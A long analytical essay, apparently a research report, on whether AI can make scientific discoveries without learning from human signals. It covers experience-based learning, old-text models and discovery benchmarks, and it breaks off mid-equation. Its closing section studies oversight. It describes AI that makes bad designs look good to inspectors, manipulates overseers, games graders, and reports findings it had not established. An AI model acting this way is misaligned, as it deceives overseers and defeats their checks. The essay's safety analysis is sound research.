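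A worked solution provides far more information. Someone with no idea how to do the 40-step proof can get all 133 bits by reading a solution. A learner that already picks the right step 80% of the time gets about 13 bits, since it would have guessed most of the steps anyway. By trial and error, that learner gets about 0.0019 bits per attempt, so reading one solution provides as much information as roughly 6,800 attempts. A successful attempt also provides 13 bits, because it produces the same solution, but the learner needs about 7,500 attempts to get one.

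These numbers overstate the advantage of reading in two ways. A program can get more from a failed attempt by reusing whatever it proved along the way, as MINIMO does. A count of bits also doesn't measure how good the information is, so a solution written with a bad habit counts as much as one without it.

An agent can also learn from what it observes, not just from whether it succeeded. If it pushes a ball and watches where the ball goes, it may get thousands of bits from a few seconds of video. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, suggest that agents use such observations to build a world model, which predicts what their actions will lead to and lets them plan. So a rich training signal doesn't have to come from people. But Vafa and colleagues' orbit-predicting transformer had a rich signal too, and it didn't learn Newton's laws. Unlike observations, a worked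 solution shows how to reason about the world, which an agent without text would have to work out for itself.

### How much can designers build in?

Garrabrant's reply is strongest for very general principles, such as AlphaZero's tree search and its training algorithm. Looking ahead and comparing the results is a sound way to make decisions, and the program didn't need human examples to do it. Evolution changes genes at random and keeps the ones carried by animals that survive, while the usual way of training a network calculates which direction to move every weight. A designer who provides both the search and the training algorithm has already skipped a lot of evolution.

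*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests how much built-in principles can achieve without a neural network. Its program, AlexNot, attempts the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which show a few pairs of colored grids and ask the solver to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples, and prefers programs that compress them best. The search is a kind of evolution that varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones, but it takes only 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles. A related version rediscovered differential equations in physics and biology from sparse, noisy data.

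This is impressive for a program that learned nothing from human text. But AlexNot contains pattern-matchers for what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that the world is made of objects that persist. The designers of the ARC puzzles based them on the same knowledge, so Case and Danger knew which assumptions would be useful, whereas someone building a system to discover unknown physics would not. AlexNot also fails on most of the puzzles. Case and Danger present it as a proof of concept and don't recommend giving up neural networks.

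Sutton has argued against building in too much. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he wrote that programs based on researchers' own understanding of a problem usually do well at first, then lose to general methods that improve with more computing power, namely search and learning. So his argument counts against AlexNot's core knowledge but not against Garrabrant's most general principles. If he is right, designers can probably supply only a few of the bits a reasoner needs, and computation has to supply the rest.

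### What would it cost to repeat evolution?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution, in a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment in our evolutionary past together did the equivalent of about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations a second. Most of these nervous systems belonged to tiny creatures like worms. Over roughly a billion years, this adds up to around $10^{41}$ operations.

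That is far beyond any training run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Companies rarely publish such figures now, but a data center that uses a gigawatt of power could do roughly $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations in a year with chips of that generation. The largest runs of late 2026 are probably somewhere between these two numbers, and even the higher one is five trillion times too small.

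The figure of $10^{41}$ was one of several estimates in Cotra's report, and Cotra gave it a weight of only 10%. There are good reasons to think it is too high. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so most of that computation went into finding food and avoiding predators. The human genome also holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to contain much knowledge of the world. Evolution mostly found a way to build a brain that learns, and engineers might find another way much faster.

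The estimate may also be too low. It counts the computation inside animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate the world they lived in. Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth through luck. As Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012, observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence is weak evidence of how often the process succeeds.

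Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Garrabrant worked, made a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation biology used tells us almost nothing about how much engineers will need, because they will use different methods. This seems right as a criticism of using the number to forecast dates. But the number is still useful for showing that a system can't learn to reason by simply copying evolution's method. It would need a method that takes trillions of times less computation.

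EQT Ventures, which has invested in Silver's company, points out that evolution produced minds that discover mathematics without having any intelligence to imitate. This is good evidence that learning without a teacher is possible. But people with essentially modern brains have existed for about 300,000 years, and they wrote down the first proofs only in the last few thousand. Newton was born with much the same brain as a Stone Age hunter, but he could read Euclid's geometry and Kepler's laws. A system that learned from scratch would therefore have to repeat both the search for a mind that can learn and the search for the methods of science, the second of which took thousands of years and billions of people.

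The second search might go much faster for a machine. Most of those people were farming, and nobody rewarded them for discovering physics. Thousands of copies of an AI could work only on physics and share every result at once. AI could also help with the first search by looking for better learning algorithms. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that a shortage of data wouldn't stop AI from rapidly improving its own algorithms. If a language model designed a learner that started from random weights, human information would reach the learner only through its design. Even the strict reading of "without human-derived signals" allows this.

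### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton expect the most capable agents to learn mainly by acting and observing the results. These agents would learn continuously over months or years instead of in short conversations, and they would act through instruments and computers as well as text. They would plan in whatever way works best, which is unlikely to be human language, and their rewards would come from the environment.

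The change in rewards matters most here. Silver and Sutton call it "prejudgement" when an expert judges whether an agent's proposed experiment is good before anyone runs it. An agent trained on such judgements can't discover a strategy that its judges don't appreciate. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn instead from "grounded" rewards, such as the measured strength of a new material or the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

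They support this with a thought experiment. An AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained on texts from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained on texts from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. To move from each way of thinking to the next, people had to form hypotheses, run experiments and change their minds. An AI that only studies our texts would be similarly stuck with our mistakes.

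This is a convincing argument that new science requires experience, but a much weaker one that human text is unnecessary, since the people who made each of those advances had read their predecessors. Silver and Sutton don't claim that human text is unnecessary. They expect agents to learn "predominantly" from experience, and note that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", because a dog learns entirely from experience, but that experience includes people. AlphaProof, one of their main examples, started from human proofs.

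Silver and Sutton's proposal also brings human judgment back into the reward. An agent with a single fixed goal would be hard to direct, so they suggest a second network that chooses which measurements to reward, based on what the user asked for. If a user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would help adjust the network. They expect a small amount of this feedback to guide a large amount of learning, which is plausible. But a user's rating of the results is a human-derived signal on both the loose and the strict reading.

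In science, the harder problem is that many important results have no obvious measurement. Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible rewards, including cost, speed, exam results and energy consumption, but none of these would have rewarded Copernicus for his theory. They could answer with the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which they and others proposed in 2021. It holds that an agent may need to develop general intelligence to pursue even one simple goal well in a complicated environment. A program rewarded only for making stronger materials might eventually learn quantum mechanics because it helps. But the search could be very long, because the program gets no reward for learning a theory until it has learned enough to make something stronger. *The Bitter Lesson* draws on decades of examples, but no one has yet shown an agent acquiring general reasoning from a single reward.

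Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents didn't "leap the gap" from simulations with precise rewards to the open-ended real world. They also expect the time that real experiments take to slow progress. They still think today's technology is a strong enough foundation, given the right algorithms.

*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a personal blog post replying to Silver and Sutton, objects that an account based mainly on reward leaves out learning from other people through language, one of our main ways of learning. This fits the calculation for the 40-step proof, since a student who reads the solution learns in minutes what would otherwise take thousands of attempts, and can still test it against the world afterward. An agent that gives up reading therefore needs some other advantage, such as running far more trials or avoiding a mistake that everyone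 else has copied.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, takes a stricter position than his paper with Sutton. Huang and Lin say that it will use "no human data to shortcut the system", and that its "superlearner" will start with elementary motor skills and work up to intellectual breakthroughs. It might even rediscover language. In *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, the UK government (2026) describes the method as an alternative to training "only" on existing data, which would leave room for some existing data. The company hasn't published enough detail to show what it will exclude.

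Ineffable Intelligence has plenty of money to try. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) put the company's value at 5.1 billion dollars in April, and the British Business Bank contributed 20 million dollars of the funding. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable chose Google in June to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. By September, the company confirmed to Kahn, it had hired six researchers and executives as "cofounders". Several of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Ineffable has not announced any experimental results yet, so its system that learns everything from experience is still only a plan.

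Its investors' evidence comes from Go. Huang and Lin write that removing human examples and learning purely through self-play raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But by DeepMind's own figures, more than three quarters of this gain came while the program still had its human examples. The version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games but used nearly the same network and training method as AlphaGo Zero, was rated 4,858. Zero, which used no human games, was rated 5,185, so removing them added at most 327 points.

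Sutton has started his own company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they describe agents that never stop learning. Most networks stop learning once training ends, and if engineers later train them on something new, they tend to lose what they had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says it is "totally curable" with a method he and Javed call continual backprop. They aim to build a system with a trillion adjustable weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. A single leading AI chip uses around 1,000 watts. Like Ineffable, Oak Lab has so far announced goals but no results.

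Sutton and Javed also disagree with Ineffable's approach, at least if its agent will learn in a simulator. They believe the real world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, which they call the big world hypothesis. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep updating its approximation as it meets new situations. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

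If they are right, a superlearner could master its simulated world and still have a lot to learn about the real one. But an agent that learns only from the real world has to wait for events to happen at their normal speed. A laboratory robot that runs one experiment a minute makes about half a million attempts a year. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the robot gets less than 800 bits of information a year from its rewards, about as much as it could get by reading six worked solutions to the 40-step proof.

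## What tests would settle the question?

When Ineffable and Oak Lab publish results, others will have to judge whether their systems have discovered anything, and how much of the discovery came from people. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested testing the first by seeing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

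### Rediscovering general relativity

Such a model would start with much of what Einstein had. By 1911 he had published the idea that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and mathematicians knew how to describe curved spaces. Nobody had yet found the equations that relate the curvature of space and time to the matter in it.

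A correct answer would be easy to distinguish from vague writing about curved space because general relativity gives exact numbers. In 1911 Einstein calculated that starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The finished theory doubled this to about 1.7 and explained the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the motion of Mercury's orbit.

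Few observations in 1911 pointed toward general relativity, which is why *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses it as a case study. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that AI has mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and is quickly mastering deduction (proving what follows from given assumptions), but has no mechanism for abduction (inventing a new explanation). If this is right, the proofs AI produced in 2026 are weak evidence that it could have found general relativity, because a proof checker can confirm a deduction but can't supply the physical assumptions it starts from.

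Five researchers published a procedure for such a test, the Einstein Test, in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026. Developers first submit their system's design and training method. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough and lets the system train on everything people knew before that breakthrough. The organizers describe the problem that scientists of the time faced, without pointing out clues that look important only in hindsight. The system can also request an experiment. If scientists of the time could have done it, a team of experts provides the data. Otherwise, the system has to propose a different one. The system passes if it finds a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it.

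The run ends when the system announces a single answer or gives up. If a system could instead submit 1,000 theories and pass because one of them was general relativity, the judges would supply about 10 bits of information ($\log_2 1000$) by picking it out. They could do so only because they already knew the answer. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that language models generate better laws than they can reliably select, so choosing the final answer is a real part of the task.

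### Language models trained on old text

Michael Hla trained two models with 3.29 billion weights each, GPT-1900 and GPT-1905, on English text from before 1900 and 1905 respectively. *GPT-1905*, which Hla published as mhla, describes the later model's training data as about 40 billion tokens from digitized books and newspapers. That model can draw on Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not on special relativity or the photon, which both go back to papers Einstein published in 1905.

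Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913 and compared it with several other models in *A Language Model from 1913*. The largest of these was Talkie, which Levine and colleagues had trained on text from before 1931. Hassabis's test doesn't work for Talkie, because many books had explained general relativity by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest testing models like Talkie on later ideas instead, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

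| Model | Weights | Training text | School science questions (harder set) | Past events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | Before 1900 | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1700–1913, 54 billion tokens | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | Before 1931, 260 billion tokens | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 4 billion | Modern | 51.6% | Not tested |

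The science questions are multiple-choice, and guessing would get about 25% of them right. For the last column, Luo and colleagues used versions of the models that they or others had trained to answer questions. They asked each one if it knew about a certain event and, if so, to explain it and give the year. A modern language model judged the answers, accepting one only if the year was right and it contained correct information that wasn't in the question.

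GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on school science, so there would be little point in asking it to derive relativity. Talkie is considerably better, but it still makes up answers freely. When Willison (2026) asked it to draw a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a modern graphics format, Talkie replied that one "was generated in 1860".

Levine and colleagues tested whether models like Talkie could learn to program in Python, which was completely new to them. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. They solved some, but their correct programs were all either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and Talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to write the function that reverses it. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding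 of inverse functions. It is still much easier than developing a new theory of gravity, although the models are slowly getting better at these programming problems as they get larger.

### How later knowledge leaks in

A test of discovery fails if the answer was in the model's training data, and keeping later knowledge out of that data has proved difficult. Talkie correctly answered that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and listed some of the laws he signed. It also contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. TypewriterLM contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both of TypewriterLM's leaks to long-running publications. Library records dated these by their first volume, so later volumes got past the filter.

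Modern software can also introduce errors of this kind. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on scanned pages that conventional software had converted to text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, because the software made so many mistakes. Newer AI programs are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

Teaching a model to answer questions is another way for modern influence to leak in. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to rate Talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, one earlier version wrote in numbered lists, like a modern website. GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern model wrote. Luo and colleagues were stricter and built every practice answer from the words of a historical source, although Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions.

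In the test of historical events, Talkie showed some knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and GPT-1900 of 0.2%. These low rates are only weak evidence that later text was kept out of the training data. A model that recalls only 5.6% of the events it should know about could have been trained on a lot of later text without showing it. A single page from a modern textbook could also reveal general relativity to a model without changing the rate.

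### Why neither success nor failure would be enough

If a model trained only on text from before 1911, with no leaks of later material, derived general relativity, it would be excellent evidence that AI can make a major discovery. It would not show that AI can do so without learning from people, because that text contains Newton's and Maxwell's theories, Einstein's early papers and many worked derivations. The strict reading of "without human-derived signals" excludes all of this, while the loose reading allows it in pretraining. Using Claude as the judge, as Talkie's developers did, would be a borderline case, like DeepSeek's use of a model to compare answers. Matching Einstein on one problem also would not make a system superhuman or general.

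Failure would prove even less, because Talkie and TypewriterLM had far less training than recent models. Training Talkie took an estimated $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, using the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly 1/25,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind R1-Zero, was trained on 57 times as many tokens as Talkie and 270 times as many as TypewriterLM.

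The old text is also a poor sample of what physicists knew. Papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, although some of the books also cover science. All of these models were trained almost entirely on English text, but Einstein, Planck and Minkowski published mainly in German. A training set of English books up to 1911 might not contain the ideas that Einstein started from.

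More old text would help, but the supply is fixed. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The supply for a 1911 cutoff must be smaller. So a model trained only on old text may never match today's best models, unless someone finds a way for models to learn much more from each page.

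### Laws that no one could have memorized

Researchers can invent a law that no text contains, instead of removing the answer from the training text. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) starts with 12 well-known laws, including those for gravity, refraction and radioactive decay, and changes their exponents or mathematical operations to make 108 new ones. Each new law appears in three tasks, once by itself, once in a simple experiment and once in a complicated one, for a total of 324. The model chooses the inputs, sees the results and submits a formula. It gets credit if the formula has the right form, whatever the values of the physical constants.

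For example, suppose gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. At twice the distance, the force is 2.83 times weaker instead of four times. A model that measures the force directly at two distances can calculate the exponent from those measurements. In the harder tasks, it is given data only on the motion that the force causes and has to infer the force law from that.

| Model | When tested | All tasks | Hardest tasks |
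|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 75.9% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 65.4% | 16.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | November 2026 | 66.5% | 12.5% |
| The same, with EpiCompass | November 2026 | 72.1% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | November 2026 | 37.7% | 7.4% |
| The same, with EpiCompass | November 2026 | 53.0% | 17.6% |

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the newer scores. They are for smaller models than the leading ones, so they probably understate what AI can now do. The paper's program, EpiCompass, makes a model record its hypotheses and the evidence for and against each one. This helped because many failures were errors of scientific method. In 243 runs with another small Gemini model, 25% contained claims that the model's own data didn't support, and in 16% the model noticed evidence against its hypothesis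 but didn't change its mind. With EpiCompass, these figures fell to 20% and 10%.

NewtonBench has a weakness, since its laws still resemble real ones. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 simulated worlds with stranger features, such as invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that periodically reverse. The model places particles and watches them move, then submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts their motion. It must do well on both to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single try and 50% within five tries. GPT-5.5 predicted the motion more accurately but passed fewer worlds, because its explanations were more often wrong. Vafa and colleagues' orbit experiments had shown the same gap between predicting and understanding.

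Models do much better on physics that people have written about. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 12 models scored over 95% on calculations in quantum field theory, the mathematics behind particle physics. Models may do better on such calculations because they depend on memory, or because a calculation starts from a stated problem, while finding a law requires choosing experiments. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the same models on experiments that reveal familiar laws and on experiments that reveal invented ones.

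Invented laws prevent a model from recalling the answer, but not from using methods it learned from people. Every language model in these tests had read about varying one quantity at a time, plotting the results and looking for a power law. So even a perfect score would not show that AI can reason this way without learning anything from humans, which is the strict reading of the question. The tests could work for a system trained from scratch, though, because the experiments take numbers as inputs and return numbers.

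### A stronger test

A decisive test would have to check discovery and independence together. It could work like this:

1. The builders train one system from random weights. They publish a list of everything that people contributed, including the design, the simulators, the measurements and the practice problems. Then they freeze the system so that they can't change it any further.
2. They train a twin with the same network and the same amount of computation, but spend part of that computation on human text.
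3. After the freeze, a separate team invents laws in several fields, such as mechanics, optics, heat and chemistry. At least one field is missing from the practice problems.
4. Both systems and a group of human experts investigate each law with the same apparatus and the same number of experiments. Each submits one formula or program per law.
5. The organizers score the answers on conditions that nobody could test during the investigation, such as much larger masses or higher temperatures.

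The list in the first step matters because practice problems can contain a lot of human knowledge. If the builders know that test designers like forces that weaken with distance, they can fill the practice worlds with such forces, and the system will do well without discovering much. A separate team writes the laws after the freeze so that the builders can't tune the system to the test. The new field tests whether the skill transfers. One set of weights should handle every field, unlike AlphaZero, which used a separate network for each game.

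The test setup can also give hints. NewtonBench labels its inputs, so a model may see that it is working with two masses and a distance, which suggests gravity to any model trained on physics texts. The organizers could remove the labels from half of the tasks. If the twin trained on text loses much of its advantage on those tasks, that advantage came partly from recognizing the kind of problem. The organizers also have to keep the systems from seeing earlier results. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, found that when agents in its hidden-rule tests could see old logs, they sometimes read the logs instead of working out the rules.

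Some of the test worlds should contain no new laws. Yang and colleagues included a room with ordinary physics in their experiments, and in 36% of their reports on it, the models described altered laws that didn't exist or gave unsupported explanations. One model reported that a gray tile had less friction because a ball rolled farther on it, but the ball had already been moving before the push. For a system trained from scratch, which hasn't learned ordinary physics, the equivalent would be a world with the same laws as its practice worlds.

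Scoring should also count missing predictions as wrong and require the right sign. Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, checked 576 NewtonBench submissions and found 14 that had valid error scores despite giving no prediction for some inputs. One covered only 770 of 4,259 points. The usual error measure also ignores sign, so a formula can score well while predicting a push instead of a pull.

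The test includes experts so that the models' scores can be compared with human performance. DiscoverPhysics ranks models against each other, so it is hard to tell whether passing half of the worlds is better than a good physicist would do. The experts should have their usual tools, but these now often include language models, so the organizers would need a rule about them. The simplest rule is to allow programs that fit curves and run calculations but not ones that propose laws, because otherwise the test would compare one AI with another.

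The test would also need many worlds. Suppose a system solves 60% of them and the experts solve 40%. With 22 worlds, the standard error of that difference is about 15 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points could easily be luck. With 100 worlds, the standard error is about 7 points, so the same gap is unlikely to be luck.

The comparison with the twin is the most informative part, and it should cover several amounts of computation. In Go, human games gave a program a head start that self-play later overcame. If the same is true in physics, the system trained from scratch will start far behind its twin and catch up as computation increases. If human text supplies something that experience doesn't, the gap will stay the same or grow. Levine and colleagues made a smaller comparison of this kind by training a second version of Talkie on modern web text with the same amount of computation. The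 modern version knew more, but removing questions about things after 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two were similar at understanding language and working with numbers.

A third version could learn first from cellular automata or other artificial sequences. If it did as well as the version trained on human text, the benefit would come from structured data in general, which people don't have to write.

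Even a system that passed would have shown its ability only in simulated worlds, where people programmed every law. A final stage could therefore use real measurements. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* describes tasks in which a model must find a formula that explains new observations better than published formulas do. Nobody knows the best formula, so it can't have leaked to the model.

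### How each result would change the answer

In the table, "from scratch" describes a system that satisfies the strict reading. A pretrained model satisfies the loose reading only if no person demonstrates, corrects or rates anything after pretraining.

| Result | Case for a yes, strict reading | Case for a yes, loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on text up to 1911 derives general relativity, with no leaks | Unchanged | Raised |
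| A small model trained on old text fails to derive it | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A pretrained model beats experts at finding invented laws in several fields | Unchanged | Raised a lot |
| A system trained from scratch beats experts, but only in a field it practiced | Raised slightly | Raised slightly |
| A system trained from scratch beats experts in several fields, including a new one | Raised a lot | Raised a lot |
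| A system trained from scratch does badly but catches up with its twin as computation grows | Raised slightly | Unchanged |
| A system trained from scratch does badly, and its twin pulls further ahead and beats the experts | Lowered | Raised a lot |
| Both do badly with every amount of computation tried | Lowered slightly | Lowered slightly |

A success from scratch raises both columns because the loose reading allows everything the strict one does. No result in the table could prove that the answer is no, because a failure counts against the learning method tried, and someone may find a better one.

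The full test would be expensive, but a first version wouldn't have to be. Training Talkie took so little computation by current standards that a well-funded laboratory could train many pairs of systems of that size, using a different amount of computation for each pair. Such small systems would probably lose badly to the experts, but they would give an early indication of whether the gap between learning from scratch and learning from text shrinks or grows as computation increases.

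## Would an AI trained without human signals be safer?

Garrabrant asked whether AI could do superhuman science without learning from people because he thought such an AI might be easier to oversee. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), he and Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, urged safety researchers to put more work into AI without human models, that is, without knowledge of how people think, behave or judge. Nearly all the practical safety proposals of the time, including IDA and debate, had human models built in.

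### Checking a system that doesn't know what people like

Their main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The operators aren't sure the AI is safe, so they first run it on invented data for imaginary cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look reasonable, and the AI supplies arguments and figures to support them. Should the operators go ahead with the real city?

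Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AI's design for a transit system more if the AI had no model of humans. The AI's operators want a good system, but they can only check whether a design looks good to them. An AI that has learned what people approve of may aim for their approval instead, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. If the AI did aim for approval, getting it would no longer show that the design is good.

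Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. If inspectors approve a design, the chance that it is good is

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{approved}) = \frac{g\,a}{g\,a + (1-g)\,b}$$

where $g$ is the share of the AI's designs that are good, $a$ is the share of good designs that inspectors approve, and $b$ is the share of bad designs that they approve by mistake. Suppose $g$ is 80% and $a$ is 95%. If the AI knows nothing about people, most of its bad designs have visible faults, and inspectors might approve only 10% of them. An approved design is then good 97% of the time. If the AI can make bad designs look good, so that inspectors approve 90% of them, the figure is 81%, and the inspection was almost a waste of time. Even an AI whose designs were good only 40% of the time would do better than that, at 86%, if its mistakes were easy to see.

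Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem completely, because engineers who change the AI each time inspectors reject a design may end up with a version whose faults the inspectors miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from training on human approval, which acts all the time, because it acts only when engineers revise the system.

A model can also learn to fool an automatic scorer. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. Under the first two scoring methods, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it hadn't established. Urania, the program that designed gravitational-wave detectors, also exploited its simulator. But it had never learned what physicists find convincing, so their judgment was an independent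 check.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. A bug that makes a puzzle-solving AI pursue its goal without limit could have terrible results, but an AI that represents what people want could, because of a misplaced minus sign, pursue exactly what people most want to avoid. Manipulation is another concern, because an AI with a good psychological model of its overseers can predict which mistakes they are likely to make. They also mention that a very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

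### Telling thoughts about physics from thoughts about people

By 2021 Garrabrant had a different main reason, which the 2019 essay had left out. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of serious effort, overseers looking inside a superintelligent system as it worked might be able to tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of them telling whether it was honestly helping them or manipulating them, because it would be thinking about people in both cases.

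Overseers could therefore stop a physics system whenever it thinks about people at all. They couldn't use this rule for a customer-service assistant, or for a system that learns from people's comments on its reasoning, because both have legitimate reasons to think about people. Garrabrant also thought that a system that models people is more likely to start manipulating them, but his main point was that overseers would have trouble noticing if it did. Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, though he was much more optimistic about oversight in general.

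Some recent evidence suggests that the easier of these two distinctions is feasible. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a monitor at Anthropic that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. It detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who examined the neurons of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. About 90% seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If this is typical, overseers might be able to find and monitor the neurons that respond to people.

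But both companies' models learned from human text, so people already have names for many of their concepts. Researchers can also find out what a neuron does by giving the model different sentences, which wouldn't work with a system that had never learned to read. Even if each neuron in such a system had one clear job, overseers might not be able to identify it. Garrabrant's rule might therefore be hard to apply to this system, though it would be easy to state.

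### What rewarding only the answer leaves open

A system that gets feedback only on its answers can reach them in any way that works. Shah said "its process could be wild", and Garrabrant accepted that this is a real drawback of training without humans. If a process like evolution produces the system's reasoning, that reasoning may be alien and hard to understand.

Garrabrant also thought there would be more of a "daemon problem", in which part of a system develops its own goals. In their 2019 essay, Kumar and Garrabrant had raised a similar risk as a drawback of human models. People pursue goals, so a system that predicts them in detail might contain something that pursues goals too, though the two thought this added only a little risk. The broader search that Garrabrant described in 2021 seems more worrying, because designers would know less about what it might find.

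An AI can learn the wrong goal even from correct rewards. In an experiment that Højmark and colleagues mention, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The two goals lead to the same behavior until someone moves the coin. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training constrains a model's motives even less than its actions, and many different motives could lead a physics system to design the same good detector.

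Human feedback can also teach a system when not to finish a task. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes an environment by how often it rewards each action in each situation. People might usually reward an agent for finishing an experiment, but not when it has to disable an alarm to do so. An automatic scorer that checks only whether the agent finished rewards finishing every time, even when the agent disables the alarm. Designers can add a penalty for disabling alarms, but only if they think of it beforehand.

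An AI trained without human signals may still reason in familiar ways. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained simple agents to find food and survive in randomly generated arenas. The agents learned to explore systematically, remember where food was and plan ahead, much as foraging insects and rodents do. Reasoners that face the same problem may converge on similar methods, as when AlphaZero arrived at chess openings that humans also play. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues needed tools inspired by neuroscience to find the planning, so even familiar reasoning can be hard to detect.

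How much it matters that an AI reasons in strange ways depends on what it produces. If the only output is a proof that Lean can check, a strange way of finding it does little harm. A design for a reactor or a new microbe is much more dangerous, because people would have to understand it well enough to know what the tests had missed.

### Learning to please the grader

A model rewarded only for results may learn to seek high scores from the program that grades it instead of trying to do the task. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behavior.

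They got around this by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy read documents with the two preferences swapped. For any behavior $f$, such as breaking a promise in order to finish a task, they then calculated

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

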